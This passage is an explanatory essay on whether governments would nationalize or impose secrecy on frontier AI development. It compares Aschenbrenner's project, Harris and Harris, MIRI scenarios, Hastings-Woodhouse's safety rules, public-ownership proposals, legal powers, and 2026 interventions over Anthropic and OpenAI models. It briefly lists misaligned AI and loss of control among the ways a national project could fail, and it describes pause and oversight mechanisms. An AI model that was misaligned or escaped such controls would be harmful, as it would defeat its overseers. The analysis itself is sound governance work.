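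He expects a milder form of control than the name suggests, and thinks literal nationalization is possible but unlikely. The companies might deal with the Defense Department much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin do, or the government, the cloud providers and the laboratories might set up a joint venture. The leading laboratories would merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his). He points out that private firms make components for nuclear weapons but may never possess an assembled one, so his project would leave companies with far more than they have ever had in a programme of that kind.

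The secrecy would be severe. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site and work in a SCIF, a facility for handling classified information. They would accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. Model weights and algorithmic secrets would stay inside, and the government would reserve military uses for itself.

Under Aschenbrenner's plan, Congress would know about the project and fund it. In a footnote, he recalls that Congress and even the Vice President did not know about the Manhattan Project, advises against repeating this, and suggests that the Senate confirm key officials. Close allies, possibly including Britain, Japan and South Korea, would join under something like the Quebec Agreement, the secret pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' nuclear work. Other countries would get peaceful benefits if they gave up their own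 superintelligence projects.

Aschenbrenner expects ordinary people to get civilian products once the world has stabilised, as airlines got the 707 after Boeing had built bombers. He also expects open-source models to survive, a couple of years behind the best. Because he imagines AI making a decade's progress in one year, that gap could equal about twenty years of progress at the old rate.

He expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre in 2026 or 2027 and the project to be under way between late 2026 and 2028. The government did restrict Anthropic's models on security grounds in June 2026, which fits his expectation that officials would react late and bluntly. It has not merged the laboratories or moved their researchers to a secret site, but his forecast period runs until 2028.

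### The commission's Manhattan Project

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to report on the security consequences of trade with China, published its *2024 Report to Congress*. The report's first recommendation is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for AGI. The commissioners define AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to what Aschenbrenner calls superintelligence.

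They propose that Congress give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and money to pay for them. They also propose that the Secretary of Defense give AI-related goods a "DX" rating, the higher of two priority levels for defence orders. Suppliers must fill DX orders before other customers' orders, so a laboratory in the programme could get chips or electrical transformers sooner.

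Neither proposal would merge the companies or put officials in charge of research. The recommendation doesn't mention classified work, clearances, withholding models or safety testing. Apart from its name, it looks more like a very large procurement programme with priority access to parts, and every contractor could still sell its best model to the public.

All twelve commissioners voted for the report and agreed that this recommendation was among the ten most important of its 32. The vote is a sign of bipartisan interest in a race, though it covered the whole report. The commission was asking the government to speed up the AI industry, and when Axios (2025) reported the recommendation, neither the administration nor Congress intended to regulate AI much.

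### Securing a project that China can see

The commission left security out of its recommendation. Five months later, Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the firm Gladstone AI made it the main subject of *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025). They spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including intelligence professionals, constitutional lawyers and researchers at the top laboratories. They conclude that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory, and argue that the United States has no lead until those laboratories are secure.

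They toured a data centre worth about $2 billion with former special forces operators, one of whom described an attack costing under $20,000 that could destroy a key component. The data centre's security lead thought repairs would take at least six months. They also found that one Taiwanese company makes 70% of the world's supply of a small chip that monitors servers and keeps running when they are off, which makes it an attractive target for sabotage.

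Other claims are harder to assess because the witnesses are anonymous. Harris and Harris also removed sensitive passages and randomised the length of the gaps. They include a dissenting view from a former OpenAI researcher, who thought the company fully understood the spying and didn't care because it expected a minor penalty at most.

Harris and Harris do not think anyone could hide a superintelligence project. Everyone they asked agreed that its energy use would give it away. Spreading the computers over several states wouldn't help, because intelligence specialists considered the links between the sites too vulnerable. Harris and Harris expect China to know about the project from the start, speed up its own work and try to disrupt the American one. They therefore want to protect the model weights, the research and the details of the buildings.

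Harris and Harris want the project's data centres far from cities, partly because municipal records and Freedom of Information Act requests could reveal security-critical details. Journalists and local residents use the same records to find out what a data centre is doing, and would lose one of the few sources that don't depend on the company or the project's officials.

Harris and Harris envision the project as a public-private partnership, probably supervised by the Energy Department, which has experience with supercomputers, security and nuclear non-proliferation. Most of the specialists they spoke to, including some in government, doubted that officials could run such fast-moving research from day to day. Private investors would keep funding the models and earn returns on any that the project could safely sell, while the government would pay for security, control of the AI systems and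 oversight. Harris and Harris want money that doesn't expire at the end of the fiscal year, but they acknowledge that Congress dislikes granting it because doing so gives up some of its power over the budget.

They make one oversight proposal that Aschenbrenner does not. Dozens of people in laboratories and government told them that company policy teams filter what officials learn, and that some laboratories forbid researchers to speak to the government. They therefore propose that overseers talk to researchers directly and constantly, and that staff have whistleblower protection and a duty to report problems. This would make the laboratory less secret from the state, though not necessarily from everyone else.

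Harris and Harris also want the United States to commit publicly to as much transparency as it can, to win over countries choosing between an American and a Chinese project. That is hard to reconcile with their demand that the project carry out offensive operations against Chinese AI efforts from its first day. Such operations would have to be secret, and Harris and Harris redacted much of what they wrote about slowing China down. It is unclear how much transparency would be left.

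They stop short of saying that the government must launch the project. Many of their measures would apply to private laboratories anyway, and they want to keep open the option of not building superintelligence if nobody can control it.

### Control without a takeover

Other analysts consider a Manhattan-style takeover unrealistic and expect soft nationalization, in which officials gain influence over the laboratories one measure at a time as security worries come up. Officials would resort to ownership only if everything else had failed.

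Part of the reasoning concerns the industry's size. Investors have put more than $1 trillion into frontier AI, and the industry employs tens of thousands of people. Some of the main laboratories belong to companies like Google, which are worth more than $1 trillion each and have built their long-term plans around frontier models. The Manhattan Project could recruit physicists in 1942 without buying out shareholders. American politicians also tend to credit private competition with the country's technical lead, so many would expect a state monopoly to lose that lead.

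The most important reason a government project might not happen is that officials could get what they want with less intervention. They could require clearances for key researchers, restrict their travel, classify particular findings, treat research papers as controlled exports or insist on approving customers. They could also place a permanent representative in the laboratory or on the board. If they mainly want to stop theft and use the models for defence, a combination of these measures would probably be enough. If they come to share Aschenbrenner's fear that a chief executive could overthrow the government, a representative in the laboratory will not reassure them.

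Aschenbrenner also expects the government to use contracts and doubts that the military will employ the researchers, so the disagreement with him is smaller than it first looks. But he expects the laboratories to merge and Washington to move suddenly, while soft nationalization can leave several competing companies in place for years.

Events in 2026 fit the gradual version better so far. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* traces the public debate over nationalization to early 2026, when the Department of War (the renamed Defense Department) confronted Anthropic over the military use of its AI. The dispute was about what the government could do with a model, not who owned the company. The June export-control order went further and cut off customers, again without changing ownership.

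"Soft nationalization," however, is a loose term. If it means anything from a routine contract to a majority of board seats, most regulated industries would qualify, and a forecast of it is hard to prove wrong. A forecast is more interesting when it specifies a measure. For example, requiring researchers to hold clearances would limit who may see a model, while requiring companies to report safety tests would let more people know about it.

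### A national project as a danger to plan for

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) think the government will likely pursue a national project, but they would much prefer that it didn't. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence built in the near future likely to cause human extinction. They describe four futures: a national project, continued light regulation, a standoff in which countries sabotage each other's AI, and an internationally agreed halt, which they favour.

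In the paper's national project scenario, the government takes increasingly direct control of American AI development, either by centralising it or by backing one developer. The government uses AI to speed up AI research and tries to gain a military advantage big enough to let it control AI development everywhere. The paper lists seven ways this could fail. China might overtake the project, terrorists might get hold of dangerous models, or the race might lead to war. Progress might hit technical limits, the AI might be misaligned, or it might not provide a decisive advantage. Finally, someone might use the AI to seize power, or leaders might be too worried about such abuse to use it at all.

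They rate the risk of misuse as high under light regulation but low under a national project, because dangerous models would reach fewer people. They rate the risks of war and of a lasting bad regime as medium under light regulation and high under a national project, and the risk of losing control of the AI as high under both. These ratings are their own judgements, and someone who trusted the government's caution more would score the project differently. The comparison is still useful because misuse, the only risk that a national project lowers, is also the risk that secrecy does most to prevent.

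Barnett and Scher expect such a project to guard its weights and algorithmic secrets. One of their roughly 400 research questions is how the project could be accountable to the public, "if this is a goal". They suggest that secrecy might make war less likely, because China might not attack a project it couldn't see, though Harris and Harris rule out hiding one because of its electricity use. They suggest that secrecy might also make war more likely, because a standoff based on the threat of sabotage needs each side to see the other's progress. Such a standoff would require security good enough to stop terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for rival states to keep watching.

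They see one advantage in centralization. If a government decided to halt development, it would have fewer developers to stop. For that to work, people inside the project would have to notice the danger and then give up power they had raced to get.

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) takes no position on whether centralization is likely or desirable. She assumes the most extreme form of control, a single project directly under the government, and uses interviews with experts to design rules for it.

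Technical staff would have to report to the project's leaders at fixed intervals, whenever effective compute grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed ability. Any employee who suspected imminent danger could have a training run paused, and increasingly senior people would have to approve extending the pause. The President could also order a halt, but only through a designated person on site, because the data centre would be cut off from outside networks.

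A board of civilian technical experts, which Congress would establish by law, would hold most of the power over safety. She models its appointments on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose five members the President nominates and the Senate confirms, with no more than three from one party. The nuclear board can only make recommendations, but hers could block work. Staff would have to present a safety case before training a model, after the first stage of training, before internal deployment, and before giving the model access to new systems or resources. Each time, the project could go ahead only if a supermajority of the board agreed.

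She would also limit how much AI could speed up the research. She reasons that if AI made the work go 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours, or more, to check it.

Hastings-Woodhouse describes what information the project could disclose. If it were a defence contract, the Defense Department's inspector general might have the power to investigate it. The law already requires the inspector general to send findings to Congress twice a year and to the public within 60 days, leaving out anything that would threaten national security. She would place research on verifying international agreements outside the secure core, with looser clearance rules, so that other countries could help. If the board halted the project over a catastrophic risk, the government would tell China and ideally show it evidence.

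Her rules might defeat the purpose of the project, and she largely accepts this. Nobody yet knows how to write a conclusive safety case for a model far beyond today's, so a board that required one would probably order long pauses. A government that had started the project to beat China would then be under great pressure to weaken the board. Congress could better resist that pressure if the board's powers were already written into law, which is presumably why she wants a statute.

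### Public ownership

The most popular calls for state involvement in 2026 had little to do with espionage. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, published in June, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill that would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and others. The shares would go into a public fund that pays money to Americans, and would give the government votes and equal representation on each company's board so it could block harmful decisions. Sanders argues that AI companies owe the public a share because they built their models from humanity's collective writing and art, mostly without permission.

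The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* opens with President Trump's remark in June that he and Sanders were not that far apart on some economic matters. Meyerson (2026) notes that the government had already made deals for stakes in Intel, U.S. Steel and about 15 companies in rare earths and quantum computing. Meyerson, a democratic socialist, welcomes public ownership but thinks Trump's reasons for it have little in common with Sanders's. Fortune (2026) reported that Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, had been warning technology executives for six months that the government would nationalize their companies. Karp thought public anger about layoffs would lead to this, a cause that plays no part in Aschenbrenner's argument.

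Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, want the government to turn the two companies into national laboratories under democratic control if investors decide that they are worth nothing. Aschenbrenner expects the state to step in because AI has become too powerful to leave to companies, whereas Schneier and Sanders want it to take over a public good that the market has abandoned.

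None of this requires secrecy, and Senator Sanders objects to decisions about AI taking place "behind closed doors in Silicon Valley". His plan would make the companies only a little more open, though. Government directors would learn about internal models, which would help with the filtering that Harris and Harris describe, but company directors normally have to keep such information confidential. A fund that owned half the shares would also lose money if competitors copied a valuable training method, so the government would have a financial reason to protect the company's secrets.

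The Energy Department owns both Fermilab, which publishes its physics, and Los Alamos, which designs nuclear weapons, so an institution's legal form does little to determine how secret it is. Schneier and Sanders would have to say which kind of laboratory they had in mind.

Critics on several sides doubt that public ownership brings accountability. R Street Institute, which opposes government control, cites OECD findings that state-owned companies suffer from political interference and unclear lines of responsibility. From the left, Jacobin (2026) reports scholar Cecilia Rikap's view that ownership does not equal control, and that an American scheme would be unfair to the rest of the world, whose data also trained the models. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that a public stake should bring no exemption from liability, competition law or safety rules. This condition is more relevant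 to secrecy, because regulators and courts could then still demand documents from a company that the government partly owned.

### Control and secrecy compared

| Plan or forecast | Government control | Kept secret | Open to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Laboratories merge under contract or in a joint venture | Weights, algorithmic secrets, military uses | Congress and close allies take part; the public gets civilian uses later |
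| U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission | Long contracts and priority for supplies | Nothing specified | Nothing specified |
| Harris and Harris | Energy Department supervises a partnership | Weights, research, site details, operations against China | The project's existence and a public commitment to oversight |
| Soft nationalization | Separate measures, from reporting rules to board seats | Whatever officials classify or restrict | Varies with the measures |
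| Barnett and Scher | One favoured developer or full centralization | Weights and algorithmic secrets | An open question |
| Hastings-Woodhouse | One project directly under the government | Strategically sensitive details | Edited inspection reports and research on verification |
| Sanders | Half the shares and equal board representation | Nothing specified | Nothing specified |

Hastings-Woodhouse assumes the most government control, but her scenario allows more information out than *AI 2027*, where the contractor remains a private company for most of the story. Sanders would give the state half of the largest companies without classifying any documents. Conversely, an official could classify one training method and forbid its inventors to discuss it while shareholders kept full ownership of the company.

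A government's reason for taking control of AI predicts secrecy much better than the amount of control it takes. People who fear Chinese spies want vetted staff and closed buildings, while people who want a share of the profits don't particularly need either. But a government can later find new reasons for control. Officials who joined a company's board to protect workers would be among the first to hear that someone had stolen its model weights, and they would already have the votes to restrict access to its buildings.

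## Whether governments would impose secrecy and could

Most forecasts of a government AI project take for granted that officials who feared powerful AI would want to keep it inside and would be able to. That assumption contains five separate claims:

1. Officials come to see the strongest AI models as military assets.
2. They learn about a new model early enough to act.
3. They have legal or contractual power over it.
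4. They would rather keep it inside than see it released.
5. The company complies.

If one of these claims is false, the government would not be directing the secrecy, though a company might still keep its strongest models internal for its own reasons, as OpenBrain does at the start of *AI 2027*. Until recently, the claims could be tested against little except history. Since April 2026 the American government has intervened several times over frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their day), and these interventions support some of the claims much better than others.

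### Models as military assets

In February 2025 Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, mocked a "doomer industrial complex". Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes how quickly the administration's attitude changed after Anthropic showed what Claude Mythos Preview could do. The NSA began using the model to look for flaws in Microsoft products, and the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to widen access from about 50 companies to 120. President Trump had revoked his predecessor's testing rules on his first day back in office, but by May officials were discussing a government review of new models before release.

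The administration's interest in AI went beyond defence against hackers. Three days after signing the June order on early government access, Trump issued a memorandum on AI for national security. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it directs the security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported. Putting an intelligence chief in charge suggests that Trump sees the strongest AI largely as a security matter, though creating a task force falls far short of taking control of an AI laboratory.

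Officials who think a model is dangerous want better safeguards and may be happy for it to be sold once they have them, while officials who think it is a weapon want to have it when their rivals don't, however good the safeguards are. Most of what the government did in 2026 fits the first view. The June order is mainly about protecting networks, and it tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to AI tools. The Congressional Research Service compares its approach to the treatment of sensors, lasers and avionics, which have both civilian and military uses and which companies sell under some restrictions.

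Some observers doubt that officials were very alarmed. A commentary in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* attributes the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 mostly to a feud. Anthropic had refused to allow the Pentagon "all lawful use" of its models, and the Pentagon had designated the company a "supply chain risk". Two weeks after the withdrawal, however, officials asked OpenAI, which had signed a contract with the Pentagon, to limit GPT-5.6. The feud with Anthropic can't explain that, though it may explain why Anthropic got an order while OpenAI got a request.

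### Learning about a model in time

Officials can learn about a new model in several ways. Earlier agreements let the National Institute of Standards and Technology test major models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported that the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The June order invited all developers to give the government access to their models before launch.

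This access didn't prevent the trouble in June. The government had run its own tests of Fable 5, but the finding that alarmed officials reached them only after Anthropic had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, blamed a lack of preparation. In remarks reprinted by PYMNTS, he said the government had hired none of the experts it needed and called its approvals "almost vibes-based".

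Models that a company keeps internal are a bigger problem. The order's 30 days of early access are counted back from a planned release, so they never begin if no release is planned. According to the order's text in the Federal Register, developers can also ask officials whether a model "under development" is powerful enough for the order to cover it, but they don't have to. So the arrangement works better for models nearing public release than for a model that a company uses only to build its successor.

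An earlier rule came closer to covering such models. Hastings-Woodhouse recounts that President Biden's 2023 order required companies to notify the government when they planned to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, describe how they would reduce its dangers, and hand over their safety test results. Because the rule applied at training, before any deployment, officials would have heard about internal models too. But it never required companies to run particular tests or report particular abilities, so officials might have known that a large model existed without knowing that it could do AI research.

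In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the government partly because it fears officials would find out anyway. The events of June 2026 make that fear more reasonable, but they also give companies a reason to keep quiet, because officials who see a strong model may restrict it. Internal use currently needs no approval, so a company could keep its best model for its own research and delay telling the government about it.

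### Legal and contractual power

No American law gives the President a general power to license AI models or make AI research secret. According to Just Security, the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory approval system in June without authority from a new or existing law, and courts would probably block an attempt quickly. Officials therefore have to use powers that Congress created for other purposes.

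| Power | What it lets officials do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Require a licence before foreigners get a technology | No hold over American users; unclear whether using a model counts as an export |
| Defense Production Act | Put defence orders first and allocate supplies | Contested when it goes far beyond ordinary contracts |
| Contracts and clearances | Set terms for staff, buildings and publication | The company can turn the contract down |
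| Invention secrecy orders | Forbid an inventor to disclose an invention | Depend on somebody applying for a patent |
| "Born secret" rule | Treat information as secret from the moment it exists | Covers only nuclear data |

#### Export controls

Export controls had the most effect in 2026. The Commerce Department can require a licence to send sensitive technology abroad or to give it to a foreign national inside the United States, which is called a "deemed export". The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter to Anthropic. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department tell a particular company it needs a licence for particular exports.

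Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of export controls on a specific frontier model. Imposing the controls took little effort. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, said at a congressional hearing in July that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

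The legal reasoning has weak points. Customers who type questions into Fable 5 never receive its weights, so it isn't obvious that the company has "released" any technology to them. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog considers whether the department could have controlled the model's answers instead, since users clearly receive those. But the letter targeted the models, and the answers did not exist yet. The department has previously said that potential access alone does not count as release of a technology.

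Export controls also don't restrict use by Americans. Anthropic switched the models off for everybody because it couldn't reliably screen its users by nationality. Greenberg Traurig advises businesses to find out which of their foreign employees can access such models, directly or through other software. If developers and customers get good at identifying foreign users, a similar order might cut off only foreigners.

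The June order is also the only intervention that restricted a laboratory's own staff, because it covered Anthropic's foreign employees. A government could use that power to shrink the group that works on a model without buying the company or changing a contract. In this case, the restriction on staff lasted about two weeks. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos* reports that a second letter restored access for Anthropic's foreign staff, and for approved organisations and their foreign employees.

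#### The Defense Production Act

This law lets the President make companies accept contracts that are "necessary and appropriate to promote the national defense" and control how suppliers distribute essential goods and services. Hastings-Woodhouse describes how a government could use it to stop private AI development without taking over any company. Officials would claim so much of the country's computing power for a national project that nobody else could train a frontier model. She thinks a literal reading of the law permits this, but notes that people dispute whether it is feasible, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

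In the best-known precedent, President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. A president who took over data centres under the Defense Production Act would have a better case, because Congress did pass that law, but judges would still have to decide whether Congress meant the law to allow that.

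The Defense Production Act is more useful for gathering computing power than for keeping secrets. It also lets the government demand information from industry, a power Biden used for his reporting rule. A later president could use that power to learn about companies' internal models, so the Act might help officials most by letting them find out about those models in time to act.

#### Contracts and clearances

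The government classifies information that it owns, produces or controls, including work that contractors do for it. Research that a company pays for itself normally falls outside that definition, but a contract can bring it inside. Once a laboratory does classified work, its staff need clearances, which require a lifelong promise not to disclose what they learn. *AI 2027* therefore has a fairly sound legal basis for making a contract the main instrument of control.

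A company can refuse the government's terms, though it may face consequences. Anthropic refused to accept "all lawful use" and has been fighting the "supply chain risk" designation in court. But the government wanted Mythos so much that, according to Platformer, some officials were trying to get more agencies access to Anthropic's models while others were phasing them out. A leading laboratory has bargaining power that an ordinary contractor would not have, because the government needs its models.

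The June order adds a less obvious route to secrecy, because employees without clearances can't read the government's classified assessments of their models. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, an article on LessWrong, includes an objection that most laboratory staff don't have clearances and have a right to know how the system works. To understand why officials object to its model, a company may have to get some of its staff cleared, even if it never signs a defence contract.

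#### Invention secrecy and "born secret"

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office can order an inventor to keep an invention secret if a defence agency believes that disclosure would harm national security. An order lasts up to a year, but officials can renew it repeatedly, and the inventor can ask for compensation. Because the process begins with a patent application, the law is of little use for the secrets officials would most like to protect, which are algorithmic methods that laboratories keep to themselves instead of patenting.

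The rule for nuclear weapons goes much further. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about how to design a nuclear weapon or produce its fuel is secret from the moment somebody works it out, even if that person has no connection with the government. Such information is called "born secret". In 1979 the government sued *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. A judge temporarily blocked publication, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no higher court decided whether the rule is constitutional.

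The rule would cover a nuclear weapon design produced by an AI model, but not research on the model itself. Congress would have to pass a similar law for AI, and would have trouble writing it because tens of thousands of people in companies and universities work on training better neural networks, whereas few people outside governments have a reason to work on warhead design.

Such a law would also run into the First Amendment, which protects research papers as speech. Courts very rarely let the government block a publication in advance. Vagle (2026) explains in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is less clear whether model weights are speech. He thinks any system for licensing them should include free-speech protections either way.

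Together, these powers work well for stopping a company from serving foreigners and for redirecting resources, but they do much less to silence researchers who have never signed a secrecy agreement. Their legal weaknesses matter only if a court rules in time, and the June restrictions lasted 18 days. If algorithmic research were running at ten times its human pace, a six-month court case would span the equivalent of five years of unaided work.

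Congress could settle some of these questions. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and the law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects hearings and subpoenas on AI. Congressional involvement would make secrecy harder but might strengthen the President's legal position. Even the Center for American Progress suggests that Congress may need to give presidents a clear temporary power to restrict a model, which Congress might be able to override.

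### Keeping models inside or letting them out

The claim that officials would rather keep models internal is the least secure of the five, though there is some evidence for it. The White House resisted wider access to Mythos Preview, had two models withdrawn and delayed a third. It opposed wider access to Mythos Preview partly out of concern that Anthropic might not have enough computing power left to serve government customers, which Anthropic denied. If officials worry about having to share computing power with the public, they have a motive to restrict access that would remain even if models became safer.

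But the president has repeatedly leaned the other way. On 21 May, he called off the signing of an earlier version of the June order hours before it was due, saying he didn't want to put the country's lead at risk (Binary Breakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026). Sacks had reportedly raised concerns (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). The version Trump signed on 2 June cut the review period from 90 days to 30.

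The restrictions did not last either. The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and customers began to regain access the next day. On 8 July the administration approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6, less than two weeks after its limited first release. In November Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

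Officials have good reasons to want AI models released. Hospitals and banks can fix their own systems with a model that finds software flaws. Sales also pay for the next model. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk consultancy RANE, warns that limiting American models could help Chinese developers sell theirs abroad. A government that wants American AI to dominate world markets can't withhold all of it.

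However, the models in these disputes worried officials mainly because of hacking, and the balance could change for a model whose main strength is AI research. When a company releases a model that finds software flaws, defenders gain as well as attackers. When it releases a model that does AI research, it helps every rival do better research, including companies in China, and no obvious group of defenders needs the model. The record of 2026 is therefore better evidence about cybersecurity than about an intelligence explosion. If officials came to believe that a few months' lead in AI research would decide a war, they might be much slower to give a model back.

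#### The secret framework

The administration has been much more consistent about hiding its rules. When agencies finished the voluntary early-access framework in August, the White House wouldn't even disclose who had seen it (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. Allen (2026), writing for the group in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, objected that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release their products and to which customers, with no oversight from Congress or outside experts. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information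 on AI Testing Framework*.

The government had to list what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) goes through the list, which covers 60 pages, seven of them the framework itself. The government cites a draft executive order from May as the framework's legal basis. The draft includes a discussion with Justice Department lawyers. In its letter, the government warns that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security".

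The other 28 records are messages to AI laboratories identifying trusted partners the government had cleared to use a model before its release. The earliest dates from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited launch, and the latest from 17 September. The messages support Axios's account that officials approved partners, rather than OpenAI's account that it only told officials who was taking part. The dates also show that the practice continued for more than two months after the restrictions on GPT-5.6 ended.

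In 2026 the public usually got new models, sometimes a few weeks late, but the rules were kept secret. This was state-directed secrecy, but almost the reverse of the October 2027 scenario in *AI 2027*, in which everybody knows that a committee oversees OpenBrain but nobody outside can use its best model. Secret rules are also open to abuse. The Center for American Progress notes that officials could secretly give one political party early access to a new model before an election and refuse the other.

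### Whether companies comply

So far, AI laboratories have cooperated with the government quickly. Anthropic received the government's letter at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and announced the shutdown the same day, although it disagreed with the decision. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 without an order. According to Axios, the leading laboratories were already cooperating in May because they saw partnership with the government as a way to avoid "more draconian steps".

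The companies complied with short interruptions and worked to end them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the limited launch "bad news" and promised to reach general availability as fast as possible. Anthropic warned that if officials applied the same standard to every company, new releases would essentially stop across the industry. It supports letting the government block unsafe models, as long as a law sets out a fair and transparent process.

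A company can afford to lose a month's revenue from its best model. If it lost that revenue permanently, it would struggle to pay for the computing power that keeps it ahead, and its investors would object. The government could replace the revenue with contracts, but Congress would need to appropriate the money, probably in large and conspicuous amounts. *AI 2027* avoids this problem partly by making the explosion so fast that the company's normal business hardly has time to suffer.

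Government shareholdings might make companies more cooperative with secrecy. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) summarises reports that White House officials had discussed the idea with Altman for over a year. In one version, OpenAI would donate shares to a fund that distributes AI profits to Americans. Trump spoke of the public becoming "a partner with the companies". But a fund that pays dividends needs the companies to sell products, so a president who had promised households a cheque would have an extra reason to allow the next model's release.

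It would be harder to make companies comply with a merger like the one in *AI 2027*, where five companies hand over most of their computing power without suing. In 2026 Anthropic went to court over a designation that lost it some government business. It seems unlikely that five companies would all give up their main asset without suing, unless their leaders were badly frightened of what would happen otherwise.

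### Ahead of AI 2027, and away from it

*AI 2027* gave a date for nearly every step, so it is easy to compare with events.

| Development | *AI 2027* | Actual events |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking ability alarms the White House | February 2027 | Spring 2026 |
| Government restricts access to a leading company's models | Security terms from February 2027, clearances by May | Export-control order in June 2026 |
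| Foreign staff lose access | Some, in spring 2027 | All of Anthropic's, for about two weeks in June 2026 |
| Leading companies | One, well ahead of its rivals | Several, close together |
| Officials and the leading company | Increasingly close partners | In court with one leader, on better terms with another |
| Rivals' computing power | Mostly transferred in November 2027 (slowdown ending) | Each company keeps its own |
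| Strongest model's existence | Public learns of Agent-4 from a leak | Anthropic announced Mythos Preview itself |

Officials became alarmed and turned to a coercive power about eight months earlier than their counterparts in the scenario. They also took a model away from the public after its release, which never happens in the scenario. Kokotajlo and his coauthors expected the government to be slow to interfere with a successful company and then to work closely with it.

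The biggest difference is that the government has no favourite laboratory to merge with. It has dealt with several companies one at a time and treated them differently. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes case-by-case interventions without clear rules. Officials who improvise this way may be able to delay a launch, but to keep a model secret for a year they would need vetted staff, secure buildings and a settled agreement with the company about who pays.

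Improvising policy makes sudden changes easier. Within ten days, the administration went from promising not to license AI models to withdrawing two of them. The next intervention could be just as abrupt, whether it tightens or loosens control.

### The Manhattan Project analogy

Many people who expect a secret AI project have the Manhattan Project in mind. In February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026) observes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that the comparison with nuclear weapons has prevailed over at least fifty other analogies for AI, and thinks it is misdirecting policy.

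She finds it useful in one respect. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of a frontier AI company can decide more or less alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions. Both arrangements give one person a great deal of responsibility. Polls show that most Americans are uncomfortable with the President's sole authority over nuclear weapons, and members of Congress have proposed limiting it.

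But a nuclear weapon kills people when somebody launches it, while a released model causes harm later, if some of its many users misuse it, for instance to attack power grids or develop biological weapons. Gibbons cites two experts who argue in *Foreign Affairs* that nuclear weapons have no real counterpart to the public release of a general-purpose technology that people can keep improving. She wants the government to have time to deal with these threats, and a race modelled on the one for the bomb would leave it less time.

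Her argument gives a government a stronger motive to control releases than the wartime analogy does, since most of the misuse becomes possible on release. It is a weaker argument for a state project, because a national laboratory under the President would address the worry about company bosses by giving the decision to another single person, who can already order a nuclear strike.

The analogy is also misleading about secrecy. The Manhattan Project made something that no member of the public had ever owned or expected to buy. When the government acted on Fable 5, hundreds of millions of people could have noticed, so no official could have withdrawn it quietly. To hide a model as the government hid the bomb, officials would have to act before the model's first release, which they can do only if the company tells them about it in time.

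The wartime project also had the advantage that the government was the only customer for a bomb and could set its own conditions. An AI laboratory has many customers, and its researchers can often find work at a competitor. The analogy fits better if an AI system becomes so powerful that its military value far exceeds what the public would pay for it. Aschenbrenner assumes this will happen, and readers who agree will find his version of the comparison more persuasive than Gibbons does.

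### How likely is it?

Forecasters have given numerical estimates of when AI will automate its own research, but the main forecasts of a government project, such as those of Aschenbrenner and of Barnett and Scher, are qualitative. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that experts disagree about whether the government will centralize development.

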